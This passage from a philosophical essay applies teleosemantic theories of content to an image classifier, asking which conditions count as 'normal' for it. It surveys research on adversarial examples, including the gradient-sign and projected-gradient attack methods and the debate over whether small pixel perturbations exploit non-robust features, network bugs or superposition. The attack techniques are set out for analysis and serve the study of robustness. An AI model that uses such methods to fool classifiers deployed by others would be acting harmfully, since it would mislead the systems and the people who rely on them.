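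A classifier in training also lacks an established consumer. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states within a system that already makes organised use of them, and that selection can fix content only where such use exists. In ordinary training, a formula compares the classifier's output with a label, and no consumer benefits or suffers from the result. The later layers do use what the early layers produce, but they start with random weights too, so the states and their use have to develop together. This may not rule out the comparison with the frog, whose eye and tongue presumably developed together as well. But it does mean that we can't identify the classifier's normal conditions just by asking what its consumer has always needed.

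### Four pictures for one classifier

Suppose a company trains a classifier on a million photographs of animals, which ordinary digital cameras took and paid workers labelled. The company puts it into a phone app that names the animal in a picture. Four pictures arrive that were not in the training set:

- a Labrador on a lawn;
- a hairless dog asleep in a bathtub, a genuine photograph of a kind that hardly occurs in the training set;
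- a Labrador photographed with an infrared camera, which records heat instead of visible light;
- the picture of the Labrador on the lawn after someone has moved each pixel value by at most one step of brightness, so that the classifier's answer changes from "dog" to "goose".

"Normal conditions" could mean that the input is probable, that the conditions explaining the training hold, that the conditions explaining success in use hold, or that the designers' specification is met.

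### Probable inputs

Engineers call an input "in distribution" if it resembles the training data. This suggests that conditions are normal when the input is typical of the training distribution, which is different from being highly probable under it. Any particular photograph is extremely improbable, and the most probable item may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. A better definition therefore counts an input x as normal if −ln p(x) is close to its average under the distribution. For the coin, that average is about 67, while the value for 100 heads is about 51.

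This definition counts the Labrador on the lawn as normal but not the dog in the bathtub. Yet the second picture is a good photograph of a dog, and if the classifier labels it "dog", the success doesn't seem accidental. The definition defines normality by frequency, which Millikan refused to do for the hoverfly. It would be especially unhelpful for a network meant to detect a disease present in one scan in 100,000, since every scan showing the disease would count as abnormal.

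The altered picture causes a different problem, because it can be exactly as probable as an ordinary photograph. Suppose that a camera's electronics are equally likely to record each pixel value one step too high, one step too low or exactly right. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values, counting three colours, so any particular pattern of errors has a probability of 1 in 3^150,528. In this simplified case, the attacker's pattern has the same probability as each pattern that the camera produces by itself.

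An adversarial pattern looks improbable only if we group patterns by their effect on the classifier, because very few of them turn "dog" into "goose". But that grouping uses the classifier's answers to define its normal conditions. "Improbable" would then partly mean "able to fool this network", so the definition could not help explain why the answer is a mistake.

It is also unclear which distribution is the relevant one. During training, the program works with the average loss over the n pictures it has,

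(1/n) Σ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ),

although the engineers hope for a low average over the whole distribution. The distribution affects the weights only through the sample. The company's million photographs could be a sample of pet pictures from rich countries, of animal pictures on the web in a certain year, or of animal photographs in general. The dog in the bathtub has a different probability under each, yet the training would have gone in exactly the same way. A theory that derives functions from what happened has no reason to prefer one of these distributions.

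Restricting normal conditions to the million training pictures would be worse, since even the Labrador on the lawn would then count as abnormal. Natural selection also works on finite samples. Ancestral frogs ate a finite number of flies, but the function of the frog's tongue extends to new flies because they would feed a frog in the same way. So the finite training set is no special obstacle if the explanation of the network's past successes applies to new pictures too.

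### Conditions that explain the training

Under the definition closest to Millikan's, conditions are normal if an explanation of how the weights reduced the loss has to mention them. For the company's classifier, the explanation might begin with light reflecting off animals into cameras. The workers recognised the animals and labelled them correctly, so certain pixel patterns regularly accompanied certain labels. Weights that responded to these patterns lowered the loss. The picture of the dog in the bathtub can meet all these conditions, however rare such pictures are.

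Since the definition concerns how a network succeeded, different mechanisms can have different normal conditions even when they are trained on the same data. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 can make 2. Early in training, the network memorised particular sums. Later it used a general method that, in effect, places the numbers on a circle and adds by moving round it. While the network relied on memory, it succeeded because it had been trained on the same sums, so new sums lay outside its normal conditions. The explanation of its successes with the circular method also applies to new sums, so they fall within its normal conditions.

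For image classifiers, the pattern behind the successes may be hard to identify. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network trained to detect stop signs using one pile of pictures that contain a stop sign and another pile that do not. From the training, we can conclude only that the network responds to some property S that most pictures in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be a property that no person could grasp. They point out that two networks trained on the same data, with some randomness in the training, can sort new pictures differently, so the two must be detecting different properties. A full statement of normal conditions would therefore have to include a link between stop signs and S.

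The definition therefore does not automatically settle whether the infrared picture falls within normal conditions. If the classifier succeeded in training by using the outlines of animals, an infrared picture may preserve enough of the outline for the same explanation to apply, but it does not apply if the classifier relied on the colour of fur. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out which it used. The bathtub picture is uncertain for a similar reason. If most dogs in the training set stood on grass and the classifier relied on green backgrounds, then grass helps to explain why the loss fell, and a dog in a bathtub is outside the normal conditions, even if the engineers never intended the background to matter.

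The altered picture is abnormal because someone calculated its disturbances to work together. Random disturbances largely cancel out when a layer adds up its products, which helps to explain why the classifier could succeed with noisy photographs. That part of the explanation fails for the altered picture. Editing alone would not make a picture abnormal, since programs crop and compress training pictures and engineers often shift or recolour them on purpose. But nobody chose those changes by consulting the weights of the network in training. The classifier's inner state in response to the altered picture is not necessarily false, since a state can be true in abnormal surroundings.

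The main difficulty with this definition is deciding where the explanation should stop. The loss J(θ, x, y) depends on the weights, the pixels and the label, not on any animal. A short explanation of the training is that certain patterns accompanied certain labels. A longer one adds that animals caused the patterns and that workers recognised the animals. If the workers labelled every wolf "dog", then on the short explanation, the answer "dog" for a new wolf repeats a past success in normal conditions. On the longer one, the wolf labels were wrong, so a normal condition was not met during training, even though the loss went down.

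This is Neander's problem about the antelope again, because every link in the chain contributed to the result. A defender of the longer explanation could reply that only the animals explain why the same patterns turn up in new pictures. That is plausible when the labels are right, but wolves look alike too, so the patterns behind a consistent labeling mistake will also turn up in new pictures.

Training also cannot favour distinctions that it never required. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a result of this kind for language models. Let W be the state of the world, X the model's internal code for that state, C the text so far and Y the next token. The lowest average loss that the model can reach with this code is

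H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model had full information about the state of the world. The second is the loss added by giving different states the same code. It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that predict the same next tokens in the training contexts (ignoring contexts of probability zero).

Suppose that the difference between two equally likely states never matters in training, so the model merges them without increasing its training loss. After release, a user asks a question to which the answer is "yes" in one state and "no" in the other. The model can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that kept the states apart could have had a loss of zero. But the merged model was already perfect by the standard of its training, so its failure in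 use does not depart from anything that the training selected.

Dalla Riva's theorem describes an ideal optimum and does not show that gradient descent reaches it. The analysis also predicts that pressure towards simpler codes will first remove the distinctions that do least to lower the loss, which are likely to include those needed only for rare cases. So the classifier may be worse at recognising dogs in bathtubs because they are rare, even though their rarity does not make the conditions abnormal.

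### Conditions of use

Users of the app may correct wrong names, and the company may retrain the classifier on their corrections every month and withdraw versions that attract complaints. Normal conditions could then be the ones that explain how the classifier's answers in use led the company to keep or change the classifier's weights. The user, who wants to know what animal is in the picture, is the consumer that ordinary training seemed to lack.

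Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of purpose for an AI system: the designers' intentions, the system's own survival in some adapted sense, and the joint goals of the human and the AI. Retraining on users' corrections combines survival with joint goals, since a version of the system lasts if it serves the people who rely on it. Cappelen and Dever do not choose among the three, but they suggest asking which choice would give interpreters the most knowledge. Most teleosemanticists could not accept that test because, as Garson argues, functions that depend on people's interests cannot explain mental representation without circularity.

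The definition does not specify normal conditions for a network whose weights stay fixed after release and whose makers learn nothing from its use. Even the company's classifier has no normal conditions of use on its first day. Feedback from users is also selective. If most users cannot tell a stoat from a weasel, they will not correct the classifier when it labels a stoat "weasel", and the history of use will contain the same mistake as a badly labelled training set.

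Infrared pictures would become normal once people with infrared cameras had sent in enough corrections to affect the weights. Altered pictures could become normal in the same way. A spam filter, for example, may be constantly retrained because senders disguise their messages to get past it. Disguised messages are then among the conditions that explain why the filter is the way it is.

### The designers' specification

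The company could specify that the classifier is for unedited colour photographs of single animals, taken in visible light with an ordinary camera. Conditions would then be normal if they met this specification. The Labrador on the lawn and the dog in the bathtub clearly pass, and the infrared and altered pictures clearly fail. People judge a fuel gauge in much the same way.

But a specification may not cover every condition. Before researchers discovered adversarial examples, designers would hardly have thought to exclude changes too small to see. A company could also excuse any mistake by rewriting the specification afterwards, unless only the original intentions count. And two companies could train identical networks on identical data but write different specifications. The same picture could then be normal for one network and abnormal for the other, even though both networks came to work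 in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why teleosemanticists cannot base a general theory on functions that come from designers' intentions. The theory is supposed to explain how anything comes to have content, so its functions must not depend on states that already have content, as intentions do. A specification can give a classifier only borrowed content, like that of a road sign. That may be enough for someone who regards the classifier as an instrument.

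### The verdicts compared

| Picture | Probable input | Conditions that explain the training | Conditions of use | Designers' specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador on a lawn | Normal | Normal | Normal, once feedback has shaped the weights | Normal |
| Hairless dog in a bathtub | Not normal | Normal, unless the classifier relies on backgrounds or fur | Normal, if the explanation of success with users' other pictures covers it | Normal |
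| Labrador in infrared | Not normal | Depends on the features that lowered the loss | Not normal until feedback includes such pictures | Not normal |
| Altered Labrador | No clear verdict | Not normal | Not normal until feedback includes such pictures | Not normal, if the specification excludes editing |

For a teleosemantic theory, the best choice of normal conditions is the conditions that explain the training. They do not depend on how often they occur or on what a specification says, and they allow a finite training set to support a function that covers new pictures. The conditions of use then need no separate theory. User corrections that change the weights become part of the training, so the explanation has to cover them too. The specification is still useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether the company or the user is to blame for a mistake.

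### Adding altered pictures to the training

Engineers can deliberately change a network's history. In *adversarial training*, the program takes a training picture, calculates a small alteration that would mislead the current network, keeps the true label, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture as well. It has to calculate new alterations throughout training because the weights keep changing.

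Suppose the company trains a second classifier in this way. Its weights have their values partly because they kept the answer at "dog" when the program altered a picture of a dog. An explanation of its successes has to mention these small, calculated alterations, so they belong to its normal conditions, though not to the first classifier's. The same altered picture can therefore be normal for one network and abnormal for another, even if both give the same answer to every unaltered photograph.

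Even if adversarial training makes altered pictures normal, "goose" is still the wrong answer for an altered picture of a dog. If frogs had lived among lead pellets for ten thousand generations, and those better at telling pellets from flies had left more offspring, pellets would help explain why the frog's visual system is as it is. But pellets would still not be food, and on Millikan's theory a frog that snapped at one would still be wrong. In adversarial training, the label "dog" plays the part that nutrition plays for the frog. If the engineers had labelled the altered pictures "goose", the training would have favoured the response to the added pattern instead.

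The change in normal conditions covers only alterations like those used in training. Cappelen and Dever mention others that can mislead a classifier, such as coloured tape on an object or a slight rotation of the camera angle. Training a network to resist tiny changes in pixel values does not by itself teach it to resist coloured tape.

The second classifier is a harder case if it still misclassifies some alterations of the kind it met in training. It is intact, and such alterations were common in its history, yet on Millikan's definition an intact producer in fully Normal conditions makes a true representation. Her theory can reply that Normal conditions explain successes, and that the alterations that kept fooling the network played no part in its successes. This reply is acceptable if researchers can describe how the network resists the other alterations, for example by ignoring certain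 patterns, and show that the description does not apply to the ones that fool it. Otherwise, "normal" would mean only "whatever the network gets right".

### Later training and recent history

Engineers can also apply adversarial training to a network that has already learned from ordinary photographs. Whether the network keeps its earlier functions depends on how far back the relevant history goes. An emu's small, useless wings descend from wings that were selected for flight, but nobody thinks they are now for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" theories, on which recent selection determines function. Selection can still maintain a trait that every member of a species has, by removing harmful mutations.

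Gradient descent can maintain a weight in a similar way. Near a value θ* that minimises the loss, the loss for a single weight, with the others held fixed, is approximately

J(θ) ≈ J(θ*) + ½h(θ − θ*)²,

where h measures how sharply the loss rises on either side. If something disturbs the weight, each step of gradient descent multiplies its distance from θ* by 1 − ηh. When ηh is 0.1, about a third of the disturbance remains after ten steps. When h is zero, training does nothing to restore the old value. The weight can then drift, like a trait that selection no longer maintains.

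Later training therefore need not replace all of a network's functions at once. Suppose the company retrains its animal classifier to find fractures in X-rays. The edge detectors in the early layers probably still lower the loss, so the new training maintains them, and their normal conditions now include X-rays. A fur detector may make no difference to the new loss. It may keep responding to fur for a long time, but on a modern-history theory that is no longer its function, just as flight is no longer the function of an emu's wing. Karen Neander and Alexander Rosenberg's method, which divides a lineage wherever selection for an effect starts or stops, would have to apply to each part of the network separately.

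These theories have trouble with a network whose training has ended. Its weights no longer vary, so there is no recent selection, and after a few years in use it would seem to have lost its functions even though it works as well as ever. Peter Schwartz addressed a similar problem in biology by proposing that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation if it is still useful. The same rule would preserve the functions of a released classifier. But those functions would then depend partly on present usefulness, so a network that nobody had run for ten years might have no functions.

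Different stages of training may also give a network conflicting functions. Garson accepts that two selection processes can give one trait contrary functions. For instance, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, and then, during an addict's life, acquired the function of pursuing cocaine instead. If a network's earlier functions survive a later stage of training, a single answer could fulfill one function while failing to fulfill another.

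Nicholas Shea's account makes error depend less on how theorists define normal conditions. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly, in response to different inputs and in varied circumstances, and if evolution, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised it. Deliberate design can replace such a history, but then the function depends on the designer's mind. Shea uses task functions to determine which outputs are successes, which correct representation can then explain, while misrepresentation explains failures. The account doesn't require a separate consumer, rivals or descendants. Landau and Keren illustrate the role of learning with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by chance. On Shea's view, the duplicate has no settled content at first but can acquire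 it by learning from feedback. The company's classifier labels dogs correctly in many poses and kinds of light, and feedback in training stabilised this, so naming the animal is a plausible task function. The answer "goose" for the altered Labrador is then a failure at that task, even if nobody can settle whether the picture was normal, and it remains to ask which inner state misrepresented what. But the classifier's success is robust only against the variations that cameras and lighting usually produce. The training also rewarded agreement with the workers' labels, so Shea's account still has to explain why the task is to name the animal and not to match the label.

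## How adversarial examples work and what networks detect in them

The company's classifier labels the altered photo of a Labrador "goose", although no pixel value differs from the original by more than one step out of 255. To decide whether that label is an error under a theory of content, we need to know how such a small change can have this effect and whether the pattern that causes it is regularly connected with geese.

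Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label of their choice. Changes that were hard to see made AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet pictures, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

Random noise did much less damage than calculated changes. For one classifier of handwritten digits, calculated changes with a typical size of about 0.06, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made every answer wrong. With random noise of size 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Some altered pictures also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so quirks of a single network cannot explain all the errors.

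### Many small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The argument starts with a single linear unit, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The best method is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then raises the score by ε times the size of the weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the total is

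shift = ε · m · n.

If a picture has n = 150,528 pixel values, ε is 1/255 (one step of brightness), and m is 0.01, each change raises the score by only about 0.00004. Together, the changes raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9.

A shift of 5.9 can change the classification from "dog" to "goose". Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of "goose" against "dog", and the unit originally gave "goose" a probability of 1 percent. The shift multiplies the odds of "goose" by about 365, which raises its probability to 79 percent.

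Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.01 and each pixel value moved one step up or down at random, the typical shift would be ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. The attacker's pattern produces a shift 388 times as large, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels, while each change remains just as hard to see.

A deep network is not a single linear unit, but the gradient describes how its loss responds to small changes near a given picture. The *fast gradient sign method* treats that description as if it were exact and adds the pattern

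η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. This is how the researchers made the pattern for the panda. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 percent. Most later experiments use a stronger attack, *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

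The linear account is incomplete. Many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the space of possible pictures, and the account assumes that a picture and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false, because the two lie in different regions. Changing a picture in the attacker's direction also crosses more boundaries between regions than changing it in a random direction. Even so, small effects could add up across many regions.

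The account also does not explain why training produces weights that let a faint pattern change the network's output. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, suggested that the boundary between two classes extends beyond the region that natural pictures occupy and may lie very close to that region. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training sample. If they are right, the pattern on the Labrador may have nothing to do with geese.

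### Useful features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these patterns do predict the label, including on new pictures. Their definitions concern a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A *feature* is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the training distribution is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for a positive number ρ, if

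E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the training distribution. So a useful feature tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1.

A feature is *γ-robustly useful* if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

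For example, let +1 stand for "dog" and −1 for "goose". Suppose a measure of how furry the animal looks has a usefulness of 0.6, and an invisible change can reduce this by only 0.1, so fur is still useful under attack, at 0.5. A faint texture might also have a usefulness of 0.6, but if an invisible change can reduce it by 1.5, its usefulness under attack is −0.9 and it points to the wrong label. Ordinary training does not favour the fur over the texture, because both help equally to lower the loss.

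Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what robustness amounts to for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values divided by its standard deviation s over natural pictures. If the attacker may change each pixel value by ε, its usefulness under attack is

ρ − ε · m · n / s.

The attacker reduces the feature's usefulness by the shift from the linear unit divided by s, which measures how much the weighted sum varies naturally. If the shift is 5.9 and s is 20, the reduction is about 0.3, and a feature that started at 0.6 remains useful. If s is 2, the reduction is almost 3, and the feature is non-robust. A linear feature is therefore fragile when it has many sizeable weights but its weighted sum varies little across natural pictures.

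### Training on altered pictures

Ilyas and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the training pictures while keeping the training method the same. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, deer and trucks.

In one experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained classifier, which should rely mainly on robust features. For each training picture, they picked another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. The random picture had no connection with that label, so any feature the classifier ignored should no longer predict it.

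The researchers then trained a new classifier on the adjusted pictures using standard training and tested it on unadjusted pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a classifier that had standard training in place of the adversarially trained one. The attacks in the table were small, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about one step of brightness.

| How the classifier learned | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
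|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt from an ordinary classifier's features | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing the pictures alone raised accuracy under attack from 4.5 to 48.2 percent, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. The new classifier was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and its accuracy fell to 21.9 percent under attacks twice as large.

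The more surprising experiment used pictures whose labels look wrong to people. The researchers altered every training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a different label, then used that false label for training. They chose the new label at random in one version and used the next class on the list in the other, so a person looking at the second training set would see every cat labelled "deer".

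A new network trained on these pictures with the shifted labels correctly classified 43.7 percent of ordinary pictures, when guessing would give 10 percent. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have labelled ordinary cats "deer" and got almost nothing right. With random labels, accuracy was 63.3 percent. On a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, accuracy was 64.4 percent with shifted labels and 87.9 percent with random ones.

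The new network was never trained on a correctly labelled deer, so whatever it learned about deer came from the alterations. When the attack changed a picture of a cat until a classifier labelled it "deer", it must have added something that ordinary pictures of deer also contain. This would explain why adversarial examples fool more than one network, since networks with similar training data would learn many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. Adversarial examples made for the first network most often fooled the designs that learned most from the pictures with shifted labels.

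The effect seems to extend beyond photographs of animals and vehicles. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images, where they generally look like noise to people.

### Leaks, containments and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to these experiments in 2019. One considered whether features visible to people had leaked into the alterations. Suppose a feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the researchers assign new labels at random. At first the feature doesn't predict the new label. But if the attack raises the feature by 0.1 when the new label is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the label is "dog", the feature weakly predicts the new label, and a network can learn from it.

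Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a simple classifier on only ten robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so a good part of the original 63.3 percent may come from leakage. (Goh compares his figure with 88 percent, but that was the result for ImageNet.) With shifted labels, it reached only 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. The experiment with shifted labels is therefore the stronger evidence, because leakage cannot explain its 43.7 percent.

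Goh also gave two constructions to show what a useful, non-robust feature might look like. One, an *ensemble*, combines many fragile features, each almost useless by itself. If 400 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.03 with the label, their scaled sum has a correlation of 0.03 × √400, or 0.6. The sum is useful, but an attacker can change it by changing every feature slightly.

A *containment* mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, a score could combine a measure of an animal's ear shape with a large amount of some irrelevant pixel pattern. The score would predict the label because of the ears, but an attacker could reverse it by changing the pattern. Goh concluded that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is flawed, because this score meets it even though the fragile part is unrelated to the label.

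Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point about the definition but denied that containments could explain their results. If an attack changed only the irrelevant pattern, a cat picture labelled "deer" would still have a cat's ears, so a new network would learn to associate those ears with "deer" and would do badly on ordinary pictures. The networks trained on shifted labels did well, so the attacks must have changed something that predicts the label. This is a good reply, but it leaves the researchers without a definition that picks out the features they have in mind.

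Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain nothing a network can learn from. He altered pictures so that one classifier gave the wrong answer while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, kept giving the right one. These pictures fooled the first classifier 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 percent of the time. Pictures made with the standard attack fooled the newly trained classifier 52.1 percent of the time.

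When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels on his own pictures, the new network classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. It had learned from the visible animals, and its answers matched the shifted labels 75.9 percent of the time. There are therefore different ways to alter a picture of a cat so that a network classifies it as a deer, and only some of them add anything typical of deer.

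He also described a task in which no faint pattern is useful. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule could classify them correctly even after very large changes to the pixels. But after a deep network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel value by 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. Stopping the training early produced a robust classifier. Overfitting seems to be the cause here, as Tanay and Griffin had suggested for adversarial examples in general.

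Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network copies the old one by learning from its labels. Suppose a mediocre classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on such labels will learn to associate green with "frog", which will often help it classify ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is what they had in mind, because copying could work on new pictures only if the copied features predict the right labels for them. They added that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the data alone are responsible.

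### How useful the features are

A pattern may predict labels without being much use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on pictures rebuilt from either robust or non-robust features. Some networks learned to recognise two edited versions of a picture as the same, others to fill in covered parts of a picture, and others to remove added noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to what the networks had learned.

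Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 percent of that accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31 percent. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit learning from labels, not "real" features.

The conclusion depends on what "real" means. The researchers obtained the non-robust features from a classifier trained on labels, and other methods may have no use for faint patterns that only help predict a label. Those patterns could still occur more often in pictures of deer than in pictures of cats. Li and colleagues' measurements do show that the patterns are much less versatile than the features people notice.

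They also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures had little resistance to stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to eight steps, networks given adversarial training were 61.6 percent accurate, but networks given ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures were only 2.0 percent accurate. They traced the gap to non-robust features that the rebuilding had failed to remove. So the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues did not fully separate robust from non-robust features.

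Crawford and colleagues also developed a test for whether an adversarial example uses a predictive feature or an accident of one network, which they call an *adversarial bug*. They show the original and altered pictures to four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If these networks change their answers too, the alteration has probably affected a feature that networks generally learn from such data. If they do not, it has probably exploited a bug.

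Another test gave consistent results. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered pictures, as the training program had done during training. Standard adversarial examples kept their false label 95 percent of the time. Those designed not to fool other networks returned to the correct label about 86 percent of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the smallest successful attacks often relied on bugs, while larger ones mostly used predictive features. Each pixel value in the Labrador picture changed by only one step, so the added pattern could rely on bugs or use predictive features. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show which, because an attacker can combine far more small changes in a picture with 150,528 pixel values than in one with 3,072. The company could find out by testing the picture on other classifiers trained on the same photographs.

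Non-robust features can also cause mistakes on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained classifiers do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that point to the wrong label. For example, a photograph of a dog might happen to contain a faint pattern that usually appears in photographs of geese.

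### Features that share the same units

Research on the internal workings of networks suggests a different mechanism for adversarial examples. A layer with n units can keep at most n features completely separate, but networks seem to store many more by letting features share units, which is called *superposition*. Researchers describe each feature as a direction in the space of the layer's possible states. If there are more features than units, some directions must overlap, so when one feature is active, those that overlap with it also appear slightly active.

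Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over all i other than j.

Here aⱼ is the actual activity of feature j, the other aᵢ are the activities of the other features, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. In a natural picture, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with the "goose" feature by 0.05, and an attacker activates each at a strength of 0.2. Their small contributions add up, as those of pixels do in the linear unit, to 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, so the layer gives a full-strength reading for "goose" although the goose feature is inactive.

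Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could calculate the true label of any altered input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it could keep the classes separate, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, the classes overlapped, attacks succeeded, and the alterations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. By changing the training data, the researchers could also control how often an attack on one network fooled another. This happened 5 percent of the time when the data left each network free to arrange its features differently, and 98 percent of the time when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

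In image classifiers the pattern was similar but weaker. An attack that made a classifier label a truck "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

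Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training removes features that an attack can reverse, because they add heavily to the loss, and this leaves fewer features to share the units. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis found that strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unaltered pictures did. But they could not change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability is due to superposition.

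If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the pattern on the Labrador is typical of photographs of geese. If interference is responsible, the pattern may instead activate many features unrelated to geese, in a combination that no natural photograph produces. On the interference account, a feature's robustness also depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature of the data could be fragile in one network and robust in another.

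Attacks transfer between networks, but this does not decide between the accounts, because similar data could produce either shared patterns or shared overlaps. The experiment with shifted labels is harder for the interference account to explain. Gorton and Lewis offer a possible explanation but do not test it. They propose that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn.

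Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all possible pictures to which a network gives a certain label, such as "cat", with more than 90 percent confidence. They estimate the number of independent ways in which pictures in this set can vary. Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 ways. For a standard network, the corresponding set varies in about 3,060 ways, out of a possible 3,072. Most of these pictures would look like noise to a person. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to one that the network would confidently label "cat".

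Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust. This correlation supports the idea but does not explain how training produces such large sets, and it fits both predictive patterns and interference. Salvatore and colleagues add that even the most robust networks have sets far larger than those of natural pictures, and that networks remain much easier to fool than human vision.

Researchers therefore have no single explanation of adversarial examples. There is good evidence that standard attacks often use patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary pictures, and equally good evidence that some attacks use quirks of a single network. Interference can produce adversarial examples in small models, but how much it contributes in large ones is unknown. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has proposed describing the useful patterns as artefacts of how a network processes its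 data.

### What people see in such pictures

If people respond to the same patterns as classifiers under some conditions, human and machine vision may differ less than they seem to. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that fooled several classifiers at once. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

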